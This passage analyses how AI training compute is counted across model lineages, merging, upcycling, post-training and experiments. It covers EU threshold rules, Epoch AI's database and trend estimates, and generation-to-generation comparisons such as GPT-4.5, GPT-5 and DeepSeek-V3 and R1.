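Model expansion does. The developer adds layers or makes existing ones wider, often by copying trained parts, and then trains the larger network. "Upcycling" turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, describe the procedure:

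1. Take a trained dense model and select some of its feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. They usually selected half.
2. Replace each selected layer with a set of experts, usually 32, all of them identical copies of the original layer.
3. Add a router, a small network with random weights that decides which expert handles which token.
4. Copy the rest of the model unchanged and continue training, so that the experts gradually become different from one another.

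Performance drops at first, because the surgery disrupts a network that worked, and then recovers with training.

Merging combines several models of the same shape by averaging their corresponding weights. The models may be checkpoints from a single run or branches that the developer trained separately on different data. The averaging itself takes almost no compute.

### How long inherited compute keeps its value

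Reusing weights can save a lot of training. Komatsuzaki and colleagues needed 58 per cent of one image model's original training time to raise its accuracy by a percentage point if they kept it dense, but only 13 per cent if they upcycled it into a mixture-of-experts model. Pistillo and Villalobos collect results on model expansion and find savings of 20 to 76 per cent compared with training the larger model from scratch. Much of that evidence comes from small, old models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium.

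The advantage fades as training continues. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts language model from scratch, and it caught up with the upcycled one after using about 120 per cent of the compute used to train the original dense model. By then the upcycled model had used the same amount, in addition to the 100 per cent inherited from the dense model. Counting that inherited compute, the upcycled model used about 1.8 times as much as the one trained from scratch to reach the same performance.

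*OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts model, repeats this test and finds that the advantage disappeared much sooner. The developers upcycled a dense 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up after using only 25 per cent of the dense model's compute. Including lineage, the upcycled model had by then used 125 per cent, five times as much as the model trained from scratch. *OLMoE* suggests that the dense model's weights had already settled into a very good state for a dense model, leaving the experts less room to develop. Upcycling also ties the new model to some of the old one's design choices. The developers wanted different choices and planned to train for 250 per cent of the dense model's compute, so they started from scratch.

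The benefit of inherited compute can therefore shrink from large to almost nothing as a developer trains for longer, and no fixed accounting rule can reflect that. Outsiders often cannot calculate lineage compute anyway. According to *OLMoE*, the developers of Qwen2, MiniCPM and reportedly Mixtral used upcycling but shared little about how they configured it.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

OpenAI once measured how much of a model's long training history had been necessary. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a network that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself for ten months. During that time, the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers repeatedly added inputs and actions. Instead of starting again after each change, they modified the trained network and continued training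 it. They called this "surgery" and did it more than twenty times.

The aim was to change the network without losing any skill. In the simplest case, where the game and the network's inputs and actions stayed the same, the new network had to behave exactly like the old one:

new network(o) = old network(o), for every observation o of the game

The network grew from 43 million to 159 million parameters. Nearly all of that growth came in August 2018, when the researchers doubled the size of its main component.

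OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, after about 6.7e22 FLOP of training. OpenAI then trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game with the final design. Rerun took about 1.3e22 FLOP, a fifth as much, and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. (Both figures cover only the computation that updated the weights, and leave out running the network to play the training games.)

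Someone who already knew the final design could therefore have reached OpenAI Five's level of play with a fifth of the compute. The researchers only arrived at that design through the ten-month run, so part of the run served as an experiment for Rerun. The run's compute belongs in the project's development compute, but including it in Rerun's total would make Rerun, the better player, appear to have taken about six times as much compute to train as it did.

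Counting only the compute used after the last change would be even more misleading. The researchers moved OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. If training ran at the same pace in those eight days as in the nine days after the match, they account for about 6 per cent of OpenAI Five's compute.

Berner and colleagues warn that their own compute figure for OpenAI Five depends on a similar choice. After training for five months on a version of the game that is now outdated, a team can restart or carry over the old weights through "surgery". The project uses the same compute either way, but the model's reported total includes those five months only if the team keeps the old weights.

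### Four conventions and a family of three

There are four main ways to count lineage compute:

- **Increment only** counts the training since the developer loaded the earlier weights.
- **Full sum of the ancestry** adds the complete total of every model that went into the new one, then the new training.
- **Largest constituent** adds only the total of the most compute-intensive of those models, then the new training.
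- **Shared base once** counts each piece of training behind the weights a single time, then the new training.

If a model has one parent, the last three give the same answer. They differ when a developer combines several models.

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 6e24 FLOP and does not release it. It then trains two models from that base, using another 2e24 FLOP for a chat model and another 3e24 for a reasoning model. Finally, it averages the weights of these two models to make a third release, without further training. The company has used 1.1e25 FLOP in all.

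| Release | Increment only | Full sum | Largest constituent | Shared base once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 2e24 | 8e24 | 8e24 | 8e24 |
| Reasoning model | 3e24 | 9e24 | 9e24 | 9e24 |
| Merged model | 0 | 1.7e25 | 9e24 | 1.1e25 |
| Sum of the three | 5e24 | 3.4e25 | 2.6e25 | 2.8e25 |

None of the sums matches the compute the company used. The sum of the increments leaves out the base, because the base isn't a release of its own. Adding it would give the correct 1.1e25. The other sums are more than double the correct figure. The full sum counts the base four times, once each for the chat and reasoning models and twice for the merged one. The convention that counts a shared base once applies only within a single model, so the family's total still includes the base three times.

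For the merged model alone, the results range from zero to 1.7e25 FLOP. Counting the shared base once gives the most sensible figure, because it includes all the computation behind the weights and nothing else. Zero is absurd for a model whose abilities came from a large training run, and 1.7e25 includes 6e24 FLOP that nobody performed. For a total across many models, it is better to sum only the compute each model added, provided that the list includes every base.

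The same double-counting occurs with real models. Llama 3.1 405B, the Allen Institute's Tülu 405B and Llama-Nemotron Ultra share one pretraining run of 3.8e25 FLOP. If each model's total includes that run, the three totals add up to about 1.1e26 FLOP, two thirds of which is double-counted.

### Whether small additions should count

Many derived models add very little compute to that used for the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024 the hosting service Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama models. They propose adding fine-tuning compute to a model's total only when the fine-tuning, whether done in one step or several, uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute.

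They derive this limit from a scaling law in which prediction error falls with training compute raised to the power of 0.15. They estimate that an improvement has to be about 2 per cent before one can be confident that it isn't chance. The compute needed for that is:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up.

The rule saves regulators from tracking thousands of trivial changes, but it measures the wrong kind of improvement for reasoning models. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning took about 0.3 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base, far below the limit. DeepSeek-R1's took about 18 per cent, just above the limit, if DeepSeek trained on every rollout once. If DeepSeek discarded half of the rollouts, the share was 11 per cent and the training would not count.

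### Ten models in one

Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. They prefer to count only the compute of the largest constituent, which gives 1e25 FLOP. They don't say whether to add the compute used for training after the combination, but their rule for direct weight updates implies that it should be added. They compare the combined model with an ensemble, a set of separate models that answer together. An ensemble mostly draws on abilities its members already have, so adding up all the members' compute would overstate what it can do.

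They admit that a developer could use this convention to hide FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that anyone does this or that it would be an efficient use of compute. They suggest that regulators may have to count all the combined models if developers start to exploit the convention.

The European Commission's guidelines already tell developers to include the compute used to train any weights that they merge, average or use as a starting point. That puts the ten models at 1e26 FLOP, ten times Erben and colleagues' figure. If each model had instead taken 9e24 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would put the combination below the EU's threshold before any further training, while the Commission would put it above the threshold, at 9e25 FLOP.

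Counting the earlier model's compute, as the Commission does, also closes a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. A developer could train a small model with 8e24 FLOP, expand it, and train the expanded model with another 8e24 FLOP. Each stage is below the threshold, so a rule that counted only the compute added at each stage would not cover the final model, even though it took 1.6e25 FLOP in total to train.

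Erben and colleagues don't apply their preference to every combination. For models merged by averaging, they count the shared base once and add the separate training of each branch. The merged model in the worked example therefore has 1.1e25 FLOP under their rules. If the company had instead used the chat and reasoning models to build a mixture of experts, the total would be 9e24 FLOP. This is hard to defend, because the mixture gets the lower total even though it can keep both sets of specialised weights, while averaging reduces them to one.

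Counting the compute used in each constituent model's separate training is the better rule for a threshold. It can overstate capability, but it counts the compute that produced the weights, regardless of how the developer combined them.

It still leaves a way around the count. The company could train its base model to imitate the chat and reasoning models instead of merging their weights. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to train teacher models, so the 5e24 FLOP spent on the two specialists would not count. The new model would stay below the threshold as long as the imitation stage used less than 4e24 FLOP. DeepSeek used distillation to combine its own specialist models for DeepSeek-V4, though nothing suggests that it did so to lower a compute figure.

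### When training never stops

All four conventions require knowing where one model ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make this increasingly difficult, and that continuous training makes even a single "training run" hard to identify.

The Commission avoids the problem by defining a model broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the same company later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Giving a later version a new name therefore doesn't reset the compute count, and developers have to monitor their compute throughout the lifecycle. A separate test applies when another company modifies the model.

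This fits awkwardly with recital 111, which describes cumulative compute as computation used before deployment. The guidelines also don't say whether the compute of separate branches counts towards one total. The chat and reasoning models in the worked family come from the same pretraining run, so the Commission would treat them as one model even if the company never merged them. If the compute of both branches is combined, the family has 1.1e25 FLOP and is above the threshold, but neither branch is above it if they are counted separately.

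When a model is trained continuously, the total also depends on the date. OpenAI Five had used 6.7e22 FLOP when it played the champions and 7.1e22 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8e24 FLOP and updates it with another 2e23 every month. If earlier training is included, the total passes 1e25 during the eleventh update, although that month's version may be hardly better than the last. If only the compute added each month is counted, every monthly version has 2e23 FLOP, however long the company continues. To make such figures comparable, a developer would have to report a saved version's date, its cumulative compute, and the compute added since the previous version.

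## What do model databases and trend lines count?

Few developers report cumulative and added compute separately, so anyone comparing many models has to rely on totals others have compiled. These often come from Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI also fits trend lines to the totals, and these lines are often the source of estimates that training compute grows four- or fivefold a year.

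### The training compute field

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its database's fields, defines training compute as the total for a model, "i.e. pretrain + finetune". The database also has separate columns for fine-tuning compute and the base model's name. The total includes the compute used to train any pretrained base, so Epoch AI lists InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, at 3.2e23 FLOP and GPT-3 itself at 3.1e23. A distilled model's total doesn't include its teacher's compute, so DistilBERT's entry is only 1.2e19 FLOP. Experiments don't seem to count either, since Epoch AI wrote in its article on GPT-5 that "training compute" meant the final training run.

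The guide's own example counts only pretraining, which is narrower than its definition. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI calculated 7.7e23 FLOP from 1.72 million pretraining chip-hours and 8.4e23 FLOP from 2 trillion pretraining tokens. Leaving out the rest of training made little difference for a model from 2023, but it would omit about 6e23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1.

The separate columns have too few entries to correct for this. Of the 3,731 models in the guide's count, 1,429 have a figure for training compute, 709 have a named base model and 260 have a figure for fine-tuning compute. So at least 449 of the 709 models with a named base (63%) have no fine-tuning figure.

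For a model built on a previously published base model, the compute column includes the base model's FLOP, but the training time column leaves out the time spent training the base model. Dividing compute by training time therefore greatly overestimates the cluster's speed.

Epoch AI may be working towards a finer breakdown of compute. A March 2026 copy of its data on the hosting site DataHub has columns for post-training compute, base model compute, and compute used for distillation or synthetic data. Epoch AI's guide defines none of these, so it is unclear how "post-training compute" differs from "finetune compute". If Epoch AI filled in these columns consistently, users could choose which kinds of compute to count.

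### What the confidence labels cover

Epoch AI gives each record one of three main confidence labels, which it defines as 90 per cent intervals:

| Label | Margin in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Known chips and training time, guessed utilisation |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Number format also unknown |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | Training time and hardware mostly guessed |

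A model's confidence label describes the least certain of its estimates for compute, parameter count and dataset size. If a compute estimate of 1e25 FLOP is labeled "Confident", the true value could be anywhere from 3.3e24 to 3e25 FLOP.

These margins describe errors in the recorded number and don't reflect which activities it covers. If a developer publishes its parameters and pretraining tokens, the pretraining figure can be rated "Confident" even if reinforcement learning added another 50 per cent. For a single model, that omission is smaller than the margin. It matters more for a trend, because random errors tend to cancel out across many models but a growing omission does not.

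### When a developer discloses only part of the pipeline

If a developer discloses too little for either the architecture method or the hardware method, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch used this method to estimate 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

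When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both took less than the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but their estimates were above it, at 2.0e25 and 1.5e25.

It is unclear exactly what an estimate based on a model's scores counts, but it is closer to effective compute than to a count of FLOP. Distillation or good post-training raises the scores, and the curve converts the improvement into extra training compute, whether or not that compute was used. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. It therefore lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 1e25 FLOP but gives no specific estimates.

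Some estimates depend on judgment. Inflection AI said Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0e25, the reported figure for the older Inflection-2, because the new model performed better. But a better model does not necessarily take more compute, and Epoch AI's choice raises the estimate to the EU's threshold.

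### Changes of definition

The three entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog* include no new definition of training compute. In June 2024, Epoch AI revised its guidance on estimating compute and redefined the confidence labels as 90 per cent intervals. In May 2025, it clarified which models count as "frontier", and in July 2025 it extended the documentation from notable models to the whole database.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. The current field guide uses the top five, but the changelog doesn't list this change.

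The count for AlphaGo Zero also seems to have changed. Epoch AI's 2024 trend analysis left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers, because most of their compute went into simulating games and they made earlier growth look too fast. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation model released a year earlier. That is too little compute to have distorted the trend in that way.

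The listed figure probably covers only the weight updates. The search used about 540 times as much compute as the learning, so including it would bring the total to roughly 3.5e23 FLOP. That would have been about fifty times the compute of the largest earlier model in the list, which fits the description of an outlier. If the figure does exclude the search, it leaves out almost all of the model's reinforcement learning compute.

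### What trend lines leave out

To compare Chinese developers with the rest of the world, Epoch AI filtered its January 2025 data. It dropped models without a date or compute figure, the two AlphaGo models, and separately fine-tuned versions of other models, such as Med-PaLM, which adapts Google's PaLM to medicine. It then kept models that were among the ten largest in their region when released, and narrowed these to language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

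Excluding separately fine-tuned models prevents double counting, since derivatives of one base model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, could otherwise fill several of the ten places.

The filter also removes models whose main advance came from post-training. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, though it acknowledges that some post-trained variants "could be significant in their own right". A trend line that includes V3 but not R1 omits the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning.

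The filter can also treat developers differently. If a company releases a base model and later a reasoning version, the trend line leaves out the later training. If it releases only the finished model, the database has no separate base model, and the entry can include all the training. It would be more consistent to keep one entry per family but use the total for its most heavily trained release. DeepSeek's entry would then be 3.9e24 FLOP instead of 3.3e24, with R1's release date.

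Other choices by the analyst can move the slope just as much:

| Models | Choice | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2018 | AlphaGo Master and Zero left out | 4.2× |
| Frontier models since 2018 | AlphaGo Master and Zero included | 3.3× |
| Language models from outside China | Ten largest at release | 4.8× |
| Language models from outside China | Only the largest at release | 4.2× |

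Epoch AI's reason for leaving out the AlphaGo models may become harder to apply. If a frontier model ever uses most of its compute for rollouts, the same reasoning would exclude that model from the trend.

### The effect on a slope

Suppose a company pretrains one model with 1e24 FLOP and another, four years later, with 2.56e26. Pretraining compute has grown by:

(2.56e26 ÷ 1e24)^(1 ÷ 4) = 4.0 times a year

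Post-training took 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining for the earlier model and 50 per cent for the later one. The totals are 1.01e24 and 3.84e26, so total compute has grown by:

(3.84e26 ÷ 1.01e24)^(1 ÷ 4) ≈ 4.4 times a year

In general, if s₁ and s₂ are the two models' post-training shares and n is the number of years between them:

growth of total = growth of pretraining × ((1 + s₂) ÷ (1 + s₁))^(1 ÷ n)

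The effect is larger over shorter periods. With pretraining still growing fourfold a year:

| Years between the models | Share rises from 1% to 50% | Share rises from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9× | 5.6× |
| 4 | 4.4× | 4.7× |
| 6 | 4.3× | 4.5× |

If the share stayed at 1 per cent for three years and jumped to 50 per cent in the fourth, total compute would grow fourfold in each of the first three years and 5.9-fold in the fourth. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that developers had started scaling pretraining faster.

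If the later model is a post-trained version of a base model that the company also released, the filter leaves only the base model on the trend line, and growth falls back to 4.0.

Epoch AI's training compute figures rise from 3.1e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.2 times a year. If half of Grok 4's total was reinforcement learning, as xAI's claim that it used equal compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining would suggest, pretraining compute grew only 3.7 times a year.

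### What the published trend supports

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier models' training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. For the largest language models since mid-2020, its estimate was about 5 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. It recommended 4 to 5 a year as a summary. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated a factor of 4.17 a year since 2018 and got similar results with the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

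As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, assuming that training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest model would use 1e25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4e25 in December 2023. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, released in those months, used an estimated 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP.

This evidence indicates that the compute used for final training runs grew by a factor of roughly 4 to 5 a year from 2018 to 2024. Whether the data included post-training hardly matters for those years, because post-training still made up around 1 per cent of compute for most language models. The trend doesn't show how fast development compute grew, since the database leaves out experiments.

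For later years, the boundary of what counts as training compute matters more, and there is less data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for the top five language models, with an interval of 4 to 6. A rise in post-training's share from 1 to 50 per cent over four years would change that growth rate by less than the width of the interval.

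### The missing models of 2026

In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute was 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4. A year later, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the trend of 5 times growth a year predicted a run of about 3e27 FLOP by then. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough to estimate newer models, trained them with less compute than the trend predicts, or both. None of the articles in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 is about the training compute of a closed model released that year. They include capability scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but those scores cannot be reliably converted into FLOP.

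Even the Grok 4 figure of 5e26 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. It reached this estimate mostly by scaling up from Grok 3, using statements from xAI that it calls vague. Performing 5e26 FLOP in that time would require 57 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, above the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical. At those rates, the total would be 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the training could explain the difference.

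The figure also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3. If Grok 4 used as much pretraining compute as Grok 3 and an equal amount for reinforcement learning, its total would be 9.2e26 FLOP. Either the Grok 3 estimate is too high, or Grok 4's reinforcement learning used far less compute than its pretraining.

Other public sources cannot fill these gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose. It has no compute boundary to compare with Epoch AI's, and a high score does not show how much compute a company used. The latest edition covers 13 companies and 100 indicators, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part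 of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added companies and made several indicators stricter.

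## How far do these choices change totals and comparisons between generations?

Developers of the largest models of 2026 have published too little for outsiders to work out how much each activity adds to the total. The arithmetic below therefore uses illustrative figures for an invented model.

### One hypothetical model, item by item

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Crashes and rollbacks waste additional compute equal to 10 per cent of the pretraining run, about ten times the share Llama 3.1 405B probably lost to crashes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on all of them once. Five trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, selected from 50 trillion that a teacher model of the same size generated. The company trained this teacher earlier with 1e26 FLOP and never released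 it.

| Component | Calculation | Pretraining only | Parameter-update rule | Capability rule | Whole-project rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200e9 × 30e12 | 3.6e25 | 3.6e25 | 3.6e25 | 3.6e25 |
| Work lost in restarts | 10% of pretraining | – | – | Open | 3.6e24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 200e9 × 10e12 | – | 1.6e25 | 1.6e25 | 1.6e25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200e9 × 50e12 | – | – | 2.0e25 | 2.0e25 |
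| Training the teacher | Assumed | – | – | Open | 1.0e26 |
| Total without experiments | | 3.6e25 | 5.2e25 | 7.2e25 | 1.76e26 |

The whole-project total, 1.76e26, is almost five times the pretraining figure. The capability rule would give the same total if both open items counted, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used for training teacher models.

Pretraining alone takes 3.6e25 FLOP, so the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 1e25 under every counting method. At 1e26, a threshold that American lawmakers have preferred, the result depends only on whether the teacher's training compute is counted, because restarts, reinforcement learning and synthetic data together bring the total to just 7.6e25. If the company had downloaded a freely released teacher, the whole-project total would also be 7.6e25, since that rule exempts open resources.

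These results depend on the assumed sizes. If the company had kept one in 25 synthetic tokens instead of one in ten, generation would have taken 5e25 FLOP, and the capability rule would give 1.02e26 FLOP even without counting the teacher's training compute.

A project one fifth the size, with the same proportions, uses 7.2e24 FLOP for pretraining, which alone is below the EU's threshold of 1e25. Adding either reinforcement learning (3.2e24) or synthetic data (4e24) brings the total above the threshold, but adding only restarts (7e23) does not. For projects with these proportions, the choice of rule affects whether the model exceeds the threshold only if pretraining took between 2.1e24 and 1e25 FLOP.

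Experiments need a separate line because outsiders know their share at frontier companies only in spending, and only roughly. Final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on development compute, which becomes 18 per cent of FLOP if all other work reached half the final runs' utilisation. At that share, the model's final run of 5.2e25 FLOP implies 2.9e26 FLOP of development compute. That total also covers synthetic data and unreleased models, so subtracting the items in the table leaves 1.1e26 FLOP for experiments. If the other work ran as efficiently as the final run, experiments would come to 3.4e26 FLOP. The estimate therefore varies threefold with the assumed utilisation, and even the lower figure exceeds the teacher's compute.

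### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Until then, every GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor, and each whole-number generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

Part of Epoch AI's explanation is its estimate that tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Post-training was still small, so tripling it took little extra compute. The new methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though Epoch AI says this figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

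Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't have time to do this expanded post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of testing, and each test is slower and more expensive on a larger model, because the model has to work through the practice tasks. OpenAI would also have needed more good tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

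Josh You of Epoch AI gave a different reason in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: OpenAI didn't have enough chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to take that many away from customers and experiments for three months. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have needed about 800,000 H100s running for months. The shortage explains why nobody saw a run of that size in 2025, but not why OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5 in 2024. The argument from returns and time explains that drop better.

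What that level was is itself uncertain. In a mid-2025 list, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate that it apparently inferred from benchmark scores. But the cluster size and duration that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending point to a higher figure. At the geometric midpoints, about 63,000 H100s for 122 days, and 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives:

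63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × 989e12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.6e26 FLOP

This is four times the figure in the list. The same cluster would have to run at about 10 per cent utilisation to give 6.4e25 FLOP. If GPT-5's final run took 1e26 FLOP, to pick a round number, it would be larger than GPT-4.5's by the lower estimate and much smaller by the higher one.

Epoch AI thinks the order reverses when experiments are included, and that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on development compute, which was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to be $9 billion in 2025. Even if OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, which would raise the 2024 figure to $7 billion, spending would still have grown.

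The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the final runs. Both sums cover the whole company, including video models and work on later releases, and GPT-5 came out in August, so it cannot have used the last months of the 2025 budget. But chips improve each year, so $9 billion in 2025 would have bought more than 1.8 times as much compute as $5 billion did in 2024, which favours Epoch AI's conclusion.

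Chip counts would be a better basis than budgets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing capacity, owned or rented, five leading developers use. But these estimates cover whole companies, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of its research capacity went into one model.

| Boundary | Which model has the larger total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | GPT-4.5, very likely |
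| Final training run | GPT-4.5, very likely |
| Final run and the training of any teachers | Unknown, but GPT-5 if GPT-4.5 was its teacher |
| All development compute | GPT-5, probably |

The row on teachers follows from arithmetic alone, because a student's total that includes its teacher's training is always larger than the teacher's total. Epoch AI notes that training compute is hard to define when a larger model generates data for a smaller one, but it does not claim that this happened here.

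### What became of the forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Compute for reasoning training was growing fast, and once it made up a large part of the total, tripling it would nearly triple the total, so the total would start growing again. New data centres would supply the chips. Epoch AI's main doubt was whether developers would have enough good pretraining text and practice tasks to use those chips.

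OpenAI's disclosures since then support the forecast. The company called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pretraining run, Brockman declined to discuss its internals but said that OpenAI had never before trained on so many GPUs. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman's colleague Aidan Clark says it was the first time OpenAI had "pre-trained" on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the increase doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning alone.

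Nobody has published a FLOP figure, but a rough one is possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article refers to 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, and OpenAI's own statements are about GPUs.) Such a chip can do about 2.5e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days without naming a source. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, that makes:

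- low: 100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 2.5e15 × 0.3 ≈ 5.8e26 FLOP
- high: 100,000 × 120 × 86,400 × 2.5e15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

The middle of this range is more than three times the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, but well below the 3e27 that a fivefold annual trend would give. Infobae also puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, but that figure follows from the same duration and an assumed price per GPU-hour, so it is not an independent check.

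If the duration is roughly right, Astra probably exceeds GPT-4.5 under every boundary. However, all the evidence comes from OpenAI and the company that sells it chips, and it doesn't establish what the total includes. OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and the GPU count may not include the chips those models ran on. Brockman also said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". The whole-project rule, which is the widest, would exempt any of that work that only reduced risks to society. Astra's total under that rule could therefore leave out compute that the parameter-update rule counts, though Brockman didn't say how much.

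### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The two OpenAI comparisons rely on guesses about closed models, but DeepSeek published its base model's parameter and token counts. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from that base model, so the pretraining is known and is the same on both sides of the comparison. The only outside estimate is Epoch AI's figure of 6e23 FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also used an R1 model to teach V3 during V3's post-training. The two lower rows of the table are based on the assumption that this teacher also started from V3's base model and received as much reinforcement learning as the R1 that DeepSeek later released.

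| What counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 as a multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 | 1 |
| All training behind the weights | 3.3e24 | 3.9e24 | 1.18 |
| Only what R1 added to the base | 3.3e24 | 6e23 | 0.18 |
| Teacher included, shared base counted once | 3.9e24 | 3.9e24 | 1 |
| Teacher included with its own base | 7.2e24 | 3.9e24 | 0.54 |

Depending on what is counted, the successor used more compute than its predecessor, the same amount or much less. The last row counts one pretraining run twice, which is a mistake for most purposes, but a developer who added the published totals of a model and its teacher would get the same figure.

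The 18 per cent increase is the right figure for the computation that shaped the weights. It is small enough that uncertainty about the rollouts matters, since discarding half of them would make it 11 per cent and training on all of them twice would make it 30 per cent. Neither the company nor outsiders have published the experiments behind R1, which could have used enough computation to outweigh these differences.

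### When a ranking can reverse

Whether a comparison survives a change of boundary depends on how far apart the models are. Let r be model A's total divided by model B's under a narrow count, and let k be the factor by which a wider count raises each total. Then:

ratio under the wider count = r × k(A) ÷ k(B)

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took 3.1e23, a ratio of 68. Older estimates put full development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Even if GPT-3 was at the top of that range and GPT-4 at the bottom, GPT-4 still took 20 times as much compute, so no plausible choice of what to count reverses the ranking.

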